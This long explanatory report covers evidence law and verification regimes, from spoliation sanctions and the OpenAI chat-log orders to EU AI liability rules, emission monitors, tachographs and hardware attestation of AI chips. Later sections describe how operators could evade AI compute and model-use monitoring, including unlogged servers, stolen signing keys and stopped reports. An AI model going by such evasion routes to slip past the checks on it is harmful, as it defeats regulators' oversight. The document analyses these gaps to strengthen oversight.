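Intent is hard to prove. In *Collins v. AutoZone, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada), the judge held an evidentiary hearing and found that the retailer had lost evidence and that the loss had harmed the plaintiff, but found no intent. The judge did find intent in *WeRide Corp. v. Kun Huang* (Northern District of California), a dispute between two self-driving car companies. The defendants let an automatic system keep deleting emails, wiped laptops and, after the court had issued an injunction, moved to a messaging service that erased their conversations. The judge ended their defense. Consilio's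 *Substantial spoliation leads to significant sanctions* notes that he was willing to infer intent from the pattern of conduct without direct proof.

Bloom based her ruling on the snapshot on Rule 37(b), which lets courts punish parties for disobeying discovery orders. She did not apply Rule 37(e), because the plaintiffs had recovered the data.

A supplier that deletes its receipts every 30 days breaks no duty under the rule if it does so before anyone complains. The rule also does not apply to a supplier that never switched receipts on, because a party cannot lose data that never existed. State courts follow their own rules, and some are stricter. New York's highest court held in *Pegasus Aviation v. Varig Logistica* (2015) that a judge may allow an adverse inference even for negligent destruction, if the other side shows that the lost material was relevant.

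### Orders to keep and produce chat logs

AI companies routinely delete user data, and often promise to, but a court can order them to keep it. In the copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang issued a preservation order in May 2025 (Duane Morris, *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, 2025). The order covered even chats that users had marked for deletion, according to Rubenfeld and Whitford (*OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms*, 2025).

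OpenAI objected, and in June District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete their chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. On that view, routine deletion could have removed the most relevant chats. The duty to keep saving new chats ended that September by agreement between the parties.

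The Times and OpenAI next disputed how many chat logs OpenAI had to hand over. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) reports that the Times first wanted 120 million and OpenAI offered 20 million. OpenAI later resisted producing even those, arguing that 99.99 percent of them had nothing to do with the claims, and proposed to search for the relevant conversations itself. Wang rejected that proposal and ordered the whole sample with identifying details removed, and Stein affirmed her rulings in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

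The patient would ask for one message, and perhaps the others the clinic sent that night, which is far less than 20 million conversations. Her request would be hard to refuse as burdensome, and a judge could protect the other patients by having their names removed. But a chat log would be no better proof of which model ran than the supplier's ordinary log. Business records may also be kept elsewhere. The OpenAI sample excluded customers of the company's business products and programming interface, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), and the clinic's supplier would reach a vendor's model through that kind of interface.

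### The European Union's new product liability rules

Under American law, the consequences of a missing record depend mostly on why it is missing, whereas the European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive focuses on whether the defendant disclosed what it had. The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and each member state has to write it into national law. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers older products.

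The new text lists software as a product, which had long been disputed, and its preamble includes AI systems and software supplied over the cloud. People can claim for death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of personal data. The product's manufacturer is strictly liable, so the claimant need not prove carelessness, and the maker of a defective component can be liable too. In the clinic's case, the supplier would probably count as the manufacturer of the sorting service and the developer of model B as the maker of a component. The clinic cannot sue under the Directive, because only natural persons can.

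A claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Articles 9 and 10 ease the burden of proof in stages.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence at the defendant's disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help a claimant who received a file of hashes.

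Article 10 then requires the court to presume a defect in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence that Article 9 requires.
- The claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely for the court to presume them. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

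Withholding evidence is riskier for a European defendant than for an American one, because Article 10 requires no finding of intent. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence "at its disposal", so a supplier that never made a receipt has none to disclose. National courts will have to decide how to treat a supplier that made a receipt and deleted it.

### The AI Act's logs

The logging rules in the EU's AI Act will close part of that gap when they take effect. Article 12 requires a high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organization that uses the system.

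These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* says the regulation has been in force since July 27, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, as listed in Annex III of the Act. For high-risk AI embedded in regulated products, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the date as August 2, 2028.

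The clinic's service could fall into either group. Annex III includes emergency patient triage, while a tool that counts as a medical device may come under the later date. The supplier might also argue that sorting overnight messages is office administration, not triage, but that would be hard to defend because the tool decides which patients a nurse sees first.

The Act does not require most providers to log a model's fingerprint, and it requires no signature. A log entry reading only "model A" might satisfy Article 12, though a switch to model B could well be a substantial modification that the log should help to identify. A supplier could also lawfully delete the log after six months, while the Directive gives an injured person three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Her claim could therefore arrive two years after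 the log was deleted.

The Directive's preamble links the two laws by treating a product without legally required logging functions as breaching a mandatory safety requirement. From the dates above, a supplier whose high-risk service cannot produce logs would face a presumption that the service was defective.

### The patient's claim in an American court

If the supplier's files contain a receipt reading "model B", the patient can show that the supplier switched models without telling the clinic, and her expert can test the right model. In a negligence claim, the court would consider whether the supplier checked model B's rate of missed emergencies before using it. For a product claim, she would first have to establish that the service is a product, which American courts have not settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over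 a chatbot app to proceed if they concerned the app's design, but not if they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. The supplier would blame the clinic for leaving the message unread, and in many states the jury would divide the responsibility as the Miami jury did.

A reliable receipt showing that the supplier used model A would defeat the claim that it had switched models. The patient could still argue that model A was unsafe for this work or that a new system prompt had made it unsafe, and she might also have to sue model A's developer.

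With no receipt, the reason for its absence decides what she can do in federal court:

| Why the receipt is missing | What the patient can ask for |
|---|---|
| The supplier deleted it after the complaint to keep it from her | An instruction to presume that it was unfavorable, or judgment in her favor |
| The supplier carelessly let it expire after the complaint | Measures to repair the harm, such as telling the jury about the loss |
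| A routine schedule deleted it before anyone expected a lawsuit | Nothing under Rule 37(e) |
| The supplier never made one | Nothing under Rule 37(e), although she can point out that it could have |

In the last two cases she would depend on invoices, network records and outside tests of the service. The strongest remedy short of judgment would give her only the presumption that the receipt read "model B". She would still have to prove that using model B was negligent or made the service defective. If the jury thought the chain of causation was only 47 percent likely, it would find for the supplier.

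### The same claim in a European court

If the clinic were in an EU country and the supplier had launched its service in 2027, the new Directive would apply. If the supplier had launched earlier, the patient could argue that the Directive still applies because the switch to model B was a substantial modification. Under the preamble, a substantially modified product counts as entering the market on the date of the change.

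A receipt reading "model B" would help the claimant show a defect, but the breach of the clinic's contract would not be enough to prove one. The court would ask whether the service was as safe as patients were entitled to expect, and model B might meet that standard. A receipt reading "model A" would be most useful to the supplier, which could combine it with validation studies of model A to argue that the service was safe.

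If the supplier had a receipt and refused to produce it, the court would presume that the service was defective, and the patient would not have to prove which model ran. Delayed treatment is the typical result of a sorting tool that misses emergencies, so the court would probably also presume that the defect caused the harm. The supplier would then have to prove that an earlier reading of the message would not have helped. The Directive leaves the standard of proof to national law. With a 53 percent chance that the switch made no difference, the supplier might narrowly succeed if the court requires only that its claim be more likely than not, but would fail if the court requires firmer proof.

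If no receipt ever existed, the patient's best argument until December 2027 would be the presumption for technically complex cases. She could say that nobody outside the supplier can tell which model answered, and offer the rerun results to show that a defect was likely. After the logging duties begin, she could also rely on a complete absence of logs. If the supplier had kept an ordinary log for six months and then deleted it, she would again have to argue that the claim was too technical for her to prove.

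## Using the record in regulatory enforcement

A regulator can decide in advance which records must exist, which device must make them and what happens when they are missing, whereas an injured patient has to work with whatever records the supplier kept. Suppose a health authority required suppliers like the clinic's to use only approved models and to prove it with signed receipts. The best guide to how such a rule would work is the experience of regulators who have relied for decades on devices owned by the companies they regulate.

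### Emission monitors in American power plants

Under the Acid Rain Program, which began in the 1990s, the owner of a large American power plant must hold one tradable allowance for each ton of sulfur dioxide the plant emits. Instruments at the smokestack measure the concentration of the gas and the speed of the flow. The owner buys and runs the instruments, and reports hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every quarter.

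The EPA accepts the figures only from a certified monitor. To certify a monitor, the plant tests it on bottled gases of known concentration, and a test team compares its readings with at least nine stack measurements made using the EPA's own reference method. The plant repeats the gas test daily and the comparison once or twice a year. If the monitor reads consistently low, the plant must multiply its later readings by a correction factor, but there is no matching correction for a monitor that reads high.

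When a monitor stops working, the plant must fill the gap with substitute values. The values get worse for the plant as its monitor's availability falls, meaning the share of operating hours with valid data. For sulfur dioxide concentration, the rule works like this:

- **95 percent or more:** for a gap of up to 24 hours, the plant reports the average of the hours just before and after. For a longer gap it reports that average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher.
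- **90 to 95 percent:** the plain average is available only for gaps of up to 8 hours, and the 95th percentile replaces the 90th.
- **80 to 90 percent:** the plant reports the highest value in the last 720 valid hours.
- **Below 80 percent:** the plant reports the maximum potential concentration, a worst case.

Suppose a plant's monitor, which has 96 percent availability, fails for 30 hours. The readings before and after the failure are 200 and 210 parts per million, and the 90th percentile of past readings is 260. The plant must report 260 for all 30 hours, about 27 percent more than the average of the two readings, and use allowances to match.

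The owner could still gain from a gap if the scrubber, the equipment that removes the gas, broke down at the same time and real emissions rose far above 260. To prevent this, the rule requires a plant with a scrubber to keep data showing that the scrubber was working during the gap, or else report the worst case.

Substitute values do not correct false readings from a monitor that is still running. In 2016 the companies that owned and managed a gas-fired plant in Agawam, Massachusetts, pleaded guilty after staff tampered with its emission monitors to make them read low. The two companies agreed to pay a total of about $8.5 million.

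Outside data can expose the same kind of cheating on a larger scale. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared smokestack monitor readings with satellite measurements after China tightened its SO2 limits. The two agreed where the new limits were easier to meet, but in the regions with the toughest limits, the monitors recorded large cuts that the satellite data did not confirm.

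Many emission limits specify an official test, often a few hours long, and some companies argued that only failing that test could prove a violation. In 1997 the EPA adopted a second rule, the "credible evidence" rule, which lets the agency, or a citizen who sues, use any credible evidence that the plant would have failed the test if someone had run it. Industry groups objected that this made the limits stricter, because continuous data can reveal brief excesses that a scheduled test would miss. A federal appeals court dismissed their challenge in 1998 as premature.

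A health authority would face the same choice. If its rule accepted only a signed receipt as proof of which model ran, a supplier whose receipts showed no violation could dismiss the developer's invoices. A credible-evidence clause would let the authority use the invoices as well.

### Tachographs in European trucks

European Union law limits how long truck and bus drivers may work without rest, and a device in the cab called a tachograph records their driving time, speed and distance. Tachographs in new vehicles have had to be digital since 2006. A sensor on the gearbox sends encrypted pulses to the tachograph, and each driver inserts a personal smart card.

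The haulage company owns the tachograph, but it cannot use an unapproved model or calibrate the device in its own garage. Manufacturers need security certification and official approval for each model. The signing keys trace back through an authority in each member state to a European root key at the European Commission's research center in Ispra, Italy. By contrast, the root key for an AI chip belongs to the manufacturer. Approved workshops must inspect and seal each tachograph at least every two years, and officers check records at the roadside.

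Drivers cheated before tachographs went digital. Security researcher Ross Anderson analyzed 1,060 British convictions from the days of paper charts and found that about 70 percent of the offenses involved no tampering. In one common trick, two drivers on a route too long for either would meet halfway, swap trucks and insert fresh charts, so that each seemed to have spent the night there. About 20 percent of the offenses involved interference with the cables, the power or the seals, and only about 6 percent involved interference with the instrument itself.

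Personal cards made the swap harder, though a driver can still borrow someone else's card. A magnet held to the gearbox sensor could make a moving truck appear to be parked, and signatures did not help because the cab unit would put a valid signature on the false reading. From 2012, EU rules required better protection against magnets and a second source of motion data for comparison.

A truck with a faulty tachograph can stay on the road for a time, but the driver must write the missing details by hand and the company must have the device repaired, during the journey if the truck won't be back within a week. A driver who cannot produce the records commits an offense. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case involving two drivers in Italy, that a driver's failure to produce records for several days is one offense with one penalty, however many days are missing. Unless that penalty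 is heavy, a driver with one incriminating day has little reason to keep the records for the other days.

The newest tachographs also let officers read some data by radio as a truck passes. EU law forbids automatic fines based on this data, which officers may use only to decide which trucks to stop. An AI regulator could likewise treat a failed attestation only as a reason to inspect, since an honest mistake can cause one.

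### Satellite tracking of fishing boats

Fisheries agencies require many commercial boats to carry a transmitter that reports their position by satellite, often every hour or two. In the United States, the boat's owner buys the unit, but it must be a type that the National Marine Fisheries Service has approved and be accurate to within 100 meters. EU rules from 2011 allowed an error of up to 500 meters with 99 percent confidence.

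Under those rules, if the unit failed at sea, the captain had to report the boat's position by other means every four hours, and the boat could not leave port again until the unit worked.

Gaps are common in a related system, the radio beacons that ships use to avoid collisions. *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch et al., 2022) identified more than 55,000 occasions between 2017 and 2019 when fishing boats appeared to have switched off their beacons deliberately. These gaps hid up to 6 percent of the activity studied. Some captains have an innocent reason, such as hiding from pirates or rival crews.

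Even accurate position records can leave a charge open to dispute. A recorded position two miles inside a closed area is hard to contest, but one 80 meters inside is within the device's margin of error. A boat moving at 4 knots also travels 4 nautical miles between hourly records, and the agency has to infer from its speed whether it was fishing or passing through.

Lawrence Yacubian, a scallop captain from Massachusetts, fought such a charge. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the fisheries service's parent agency, relied on satellite positions to find that his boat had entered a closed area in 1998, and he disputed the positions. In *Lobsters, Inc. v. Evans* (2004), a federal court accepted them as sufficient support for that finding, but it did not accept the agency's separate finding that he had made a false statement. He later settled. In 2011 the Commerce Department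 returned $330,000 to him after a retired judge it had appointed to review such cases criticized how officials had pursued him.

### How a court reviews an agency's reliance on a device

In Yacubian's case, an administrative judge inside the agency decided where the boat had been. The court asked only whether substantial evidence supported that finding, meaning enough evidence that a reasonable person could accept it. The agency would win even if reasonable people could disagree about the boat's positions.

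The clinic's patient, at trial, would put her doubts about the device to a jury that had not yet made up its mind. The procedure differs in other ways too:

- Federal agencies need not follow the rules of evidence that govern a jury trial. In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), the Supreme Court held that written medical reports, though hearsay, could be substantial evidence.
- The reviewing court normally considers only the record the agency had before it, so a company that saves its best expert for the appeal is usually too late.
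- A company may have to attack the device before the agency ever uses it. Under the Clean Air Act, a challenge to a national rule must reach the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, and nobody can raise it later as a defense to enforcement.

Much of the value of writing a device into a rule comes from that last restriction. A plant can still argue that its own monitor broke down on a particular day, but it can't argue that monitors of that type are unsuitable. The clinic's supplier would be in the same position if the health authority's rule had named a type of attestation and the supplier had let the deadline pass.

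Courts strike down devices and tests that fail to measure what the agency cares about. In *Columbia Falls Aluminum Co. v. EPA* (1998), the agency used a standard laboratory test to predict what would leach out of treated waste from aluminum smelting. Real leachate at the disposal site contained far more arsenic and fluoride than the test predicted, and the EPA knew it. The court found it arbitrary for the EPA to keep relying on the test. An AI rule that treated a processor-only receipt as proof about the GPU could be challenged on the same ground.

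Agencies also cannot always decide cases in their own hearings. When the EPA sues a plant for civil penalties in federal court, the usual rules of evidence apply. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties for fraud. Lower courts have since had to determine which other agencies' penalties the ruling covers.

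### Signed compute accounts and workload reports

AI rules already use a quantity that a device could measure, the number of basic arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations, used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties, if training took more than 10²⁵ of these operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. None of the three has an independent technical way to check these figures.

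The Commission's 2025 guidelines let a developer estimate the total from its hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the training time, H each chip's peak speed and U the average share of that peak the chips achieved. The estimate may be off by up to 30 percent.

Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the chips average 40% of their peak (U = 0.40), the total is 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the 10²⁵ threshold, but at U = 0.35 it is 9.1 × 10²⁴, just under. An outsider can check the number of chips from invoices and the time from electricity bills, but U comes from the developer's own logs.

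A signed count from each chip would settle it. A regulator could then also borrow the power-plant rule and treat any missing hours as hours at full speed, which would give the developer a good reason to keep the counters running. In the example with U at 0.35, three missing days would bring the reported total to 1.08 × 10²⁵.

Ansari compares three designs for such a meter. The first spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip. The second puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case and routes everything the AI chip sends or receives through it. The third and cheapest adapts the performance counters already in chips such as Nvidia's H100. Ansari considers it the weakest against a dishonest operator, because engineers designed the counters for debugging and anyone who controls the firmware can access them. Ansari suggests using the counters for domestic regulation of cooperative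 companies and the enclosed processor where more is at stake. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years, and that the chips would take 4 more years to become common.

A meter would count accurately but still miss some powerful models, because developers can fine-tune an existing model, copy abilities from a larger one, enlarge a model after training, or use more computation when the model answers. According to Ansari's later study of deployed models, the threshold rules in all three places do not address computation after training, the stage at which the clinic's patient was harmed.

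Workload reports would describe what the chips were doing. In a protected environment, a developer could prove to a regulator that it had run a particular safety test, or kept a banned dataset out of training, without revealing the model. A cloud company can also guess what a customer is running from power use, network traffic and chip activity. Classifiers using these signals have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, though nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work.

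### Location checks for exported chips

Of the possible hardware records, American lawmakers are closest to requiring one of a chip's location. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have moved them there through other countries. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for exported chips that can show whether anyone has diverted them. The version a House committee passed in March gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

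The bill had not become law by December 5, 2026. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

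Commerce would still choose the mechanism, and its choice would determine how good the evidence is. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: facility inspections, company attestations (which are only paperwork) and location signals that a chip sends when pinged. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require surprise ones, so an owner could move chips before the inspector arrived.

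The ping relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than

d = 300 km × t / 2

because no signal travels faster than 300 kilometers per millisecond. A reply to a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds puts the chip within 450 kilometers. Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, could not reply in under 17.

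A smuggler therefore can't make a distant chip seem close unless someone has extracted its signing key and uses a copy in Singapore to sign the replies. A slow reply is much weaker evidence that a chip is far away, since a busy network can also delay replies from a nearby one. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a Georgetown research center, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but not from a data center just across the strait in Malaysia.

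The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Congressman Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them.

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been optional. The software is meant to verify the identity and location of chips for Commerce Department audits, and it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. The company had stressed in an earlier post that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology. Bloomberg described the change as a shift from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls, according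 to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

The software uses the same kind of attestation as the clinic's record. According to Nvidia, a program on the customer's server collects the GPUs' attestations and sends them to an Nvidia service, which checks them against Nvidia's own reference values daily or on request. The system estimates location from server data and communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

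The record has gaps that matter to an auditor. Attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not on the H100 or H200. Nvidia verifies the reports itself, though it faces scrutiny over its own exports. The customer runs the server that hosts the program, so a chip can stop reporting. Nvidia's announcement mentions continued site visits but no penalty if reports stop.

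Even a perfect location check would not show who is using the chip. A company in China can rent a GPU in Malaysia that has never moved. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the Commerce Department issued separate rules on remote access in November, requiring a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

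### What the European AI Office can demand

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models and has been able to enforce the AI Act against them since August 2026. It can demand documents, including the estimate of training compute, and can evaluate a model itself or have independent experts do so. It can request access for an evaluation through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including the source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

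Fines for refusing access or giving false information, as well as for breaking the main duties, can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, which is a closer review than American courts usually give an agency's factual findings.

None of these provisions requires a hardware device. The Office could ask a developer for attestations as one of the "technical means", but a developer that never produced any would have none to give. The Act also doesn't assign a substitute value to a missing compute figure, so the Office has to make its own estimate and defend it.

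National authorities would do most of the enforcement for the clinic's service, relying largely on the logs that the Act will require of high-risk systems. The AI Office could get involved through the developer of model A or model B, but testing either model would not show which one produced the patient's answer.

### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's April 2026 study rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms from the published literature on a four-step scale. "Deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or production systems, "near-term" ones need engineering but no new research, "R&D" ones are plausible but lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Many get two ratings because a simple version is closer to use than a strong one.

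| Mechanism | Rating | Rating of the other version |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Deployable | |
| Classifying workloads | Deployable with cooperative customers | Near-term against evasion |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | |
| Power monitoring | Deployable for rough detection | Near-term for identifying AI |
| On-chip compute meter | R&D | |
| Chip location checks | Near-term in software | R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
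| Chip registry | Near-term | Deployable for analysis of trade data |
| Attested workload reports | R&D | |
| Cryptographic proof of training | R&D | |
| Separate "guarantee" processor | R&D | |
| Attestation tied to a renewable license | Near-term on commercial hardware | R&D against determined attackers |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative | |
| On-site inspection | Deployable | |
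| Denying access to cloud services | Deployable | |
| Limits on links between chips | Near-term for limits on cluster size | Speculative in the chip |
| Off-switches in the chip | R&D | |
| Remote slowing or disabling | R&D technically | Speculative politically |
| Export controls | Deployable | |
| Compute licensing | Deployable as reporting | R&D if hardware enforces it |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Deployable for monitoring | Near-term for full production controls |

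Most of the deployable entries are paperwork, inspections or access controls. The mechanisms that would produce signed evidence about a computation are mostly in research and development. For workload reports, this is partly because frontier training uses hundreds or thousands of GPUs at once, which the protected modes Ansari examined did not support.

Ansari's September study applies the scale to 20 mechanisms for models already in use, including the attested answers the clinic would want. Fifteen use technology that a major provider already sells. The rating measures only whether the technology exists, and how well the technology resists cheating requires a separate assessment. A second rater scored seven of the 20, matching the first rating on five and differing by one step on the other two.

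### Whether a chip only repeats what its operator wants

Criticism of self-reporting applies to parts of the record, such as the typed name "model A", because the operator owns the chip, installs the reporting program and decides which machines to enroll.

The operator has much less control over the measurements. To get a false fingerprint of its firmware signed, it would have to break the hardware or steal a key. A smokestack monitor is easier to tamper with, since a technician can adjust it with a screwdriver, but inspectors can test it with a bottle of gas whose concentration they know. A health inspector could run a similar test by making the supplier's server load a known model, without warning, and checking that the receipt changes.

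Ansari's September study finds that the mechanisms are ready only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have modest skills. None was adequate against a state that ran the model itself. The clinic's supplier falls between those two cases. It has money at stake and owns the hardware, but by tampering it would risk prosecution for the sake of one contract. Ansari's April study argues that rules should aim to make tampering detectable, because no hardware can rule it out.

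Tampering may also be the lesser problem. Most of Anderson's convicted drivers left the device alone and worked around it, and a dishonest supplier would probably do the same by sending some messages to model B on a server that makes no receipts. No improvement to the chip would catch this, so the rule has to penalize gaps in the record heavily.

In the earlier example, the clinic sent 212 messages in a night and the supplier produced 180 receipts, a rate of 85 percent. Under a rule copied from power plant regulation, the authority would treat the other 32 messages as handled by an unapproved model unless the supplier proved otherwise. An honest supplier with a faulty server would lose out, as an honest power plant does, so it would have a reason to fix the fault. The count of 212 must come from the clinic, because a supplier that hid the messages as well as the receipts would report 100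 percent.

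## Using the record to find a breach of a treaty

A health authority can decide what a missing record means and fine the supplier that lost it, but no authority has that power over a state. Suppose two rival states agree that companies may offer the public only AI models that have passed a joint safety test. Model A passed and model B did not. The clinic's supplier runs its servers in one of these states, the host. The other state accuses the host of letting suppliers use model B. The host denies it and presents the supplier's signed receipts, which name model A.

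International law does not normally treat a company's acts as acts of the state, so the treaty would have to make each state responsible for the models its companies run. Even then, the accuser would need to show a pattern, because a single night's use of a wrong model would look like the supplier's own lapse.

### Who decides that a state has broken a treaty

Some treaties leave fact-finding to an inspectorate. In April 2020 investigators at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded that Syria's air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah three years earlier. They required "reasonable grounds" to believe it, a lower standard than a criminal court's. They could not punish anyone, but a year later the member states voted 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights, including its right to vote.

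The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, leaves the decision to a political board of 35 governments. Inspectors collect data, the director general reports on it, and the board votes. The board can refer the state to the UN Security Council. Under the agency's standard agreement, the board can act without finding that the state diverted anything, if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". A state that merely withholds its records therefore risks action by the board.

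Where a treaty has no such body, the other parties judge for themselves. In 2019 the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, because it believed a new Russian missile could fly farther than 500 kilometers. Russia denied this and displayed the missile's launch canister. The United States kept most of its intelligence secret, so other governments had to choose which side to believe. NATO's members backed the United States.

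A court can also decide whether a state has breached a treaty, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ) hears only cases between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and many arms-control treaties do not give it jurisdiction.

### How the International Court of Justice weighs evidence

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has almost no rules that exclude evidence. Its judges admit nearly everything, decide how much weight to give it, and require stronger proof for more serious charges.

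The International Court of Justice relied on circumstantial evidence in its first contested case, *Corfu Channel* (1949). Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not show who had laid the mines. The court reasoned that a state often cannot get direct proof of events on territory that another state controls, so it should be free to rely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences "leave no room for reasonable doubt". The court sent naval experts to the coast, and they concluded that Albanian lookouts would have noticed the minelaying if they had kept a normal watch. The court held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships.

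Britain also alleged that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's help. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen mines loaded onto Yugoslav ships. The court found his testimony insufficient to prove a charge of such "exceptional gravity".

Two rulings on evidence in the same case would matter to the AI dispute. Britain had swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission. The court held that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty but still relied on the recovered mines as evidence. Britain also refused to produce certain naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion from the refusal. A host that withheld its servers' logs on security grounds could cite that ruling, whereas a European court hearing the patient's claim could presume a defect from a similar refusal.

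A mark on the hardware may not be enough to prove who used it. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the United States accused Iran of laying a mine that had damaged an American warship. Other mines in the same area carried serial numbers matching those on mines found aboard an Iranian ship. The International Court of Justice called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". A signing key identifies a chip much as a serial number identifies a mine, so the court would still ask who had used the chip.

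*Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007) set the highest standard of proof. A charge as grave as genocide must be proved by evidence that is "fully conclusive", and the court will infer a state's intent from circumstances only if no other inference is reasonable. The court found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica but was not directly responsible for it (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007, *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*). The accused host in the AI dispute might likewise be liable for failing to stop its suppliers even if nobody could prove that it had ordered the switch to model B.

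Opinio Juris' *From fact finding to fact proving at the ICJ* (2026) argued in May that the International Court of Justice's approach was "structurally designed to make genocide findings institutionally rare". Six months later the court made its first such finding. According to Amos's *The Court Finally Said the Word* (2026), it held by nine votes to six in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. Myanmar had kept UN investigators out of the country, so they worked from refugees' testimony and satellite images. Before the judgment, Just Security had pointed out that the court would examine the reliability of the investigators' findings itself, even if Myanmar did not challenge them. In 2007 the court had called the factual findings of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal "highly persuasive" because that tribunal had tested its evidence by cross-examination.

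A thesis by Bills finds the court more flexible when the allegations are less grave. An allegation that the host supervised its suppliers badly would probably count as less grave. The judges would probably ask for much more evidence if the accuser alleged that the host's government had secretly run a banned model and forged thousands of receipts to hide it.

### Cameras and seals in nuclear plants

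The IAEA has the longest experience of running its own recording devices inside states' buildings. Its cameras film places such as storage pools for spent reactor fuel, and each camera signs its images with a secret key stored inside its housing. Inspectors check the signatures to see whether anyone has altered or replaced an image. Some cameras and sensors send encrypted data to the agency's headquarters in Vienna, and others store it until an inspector visits.

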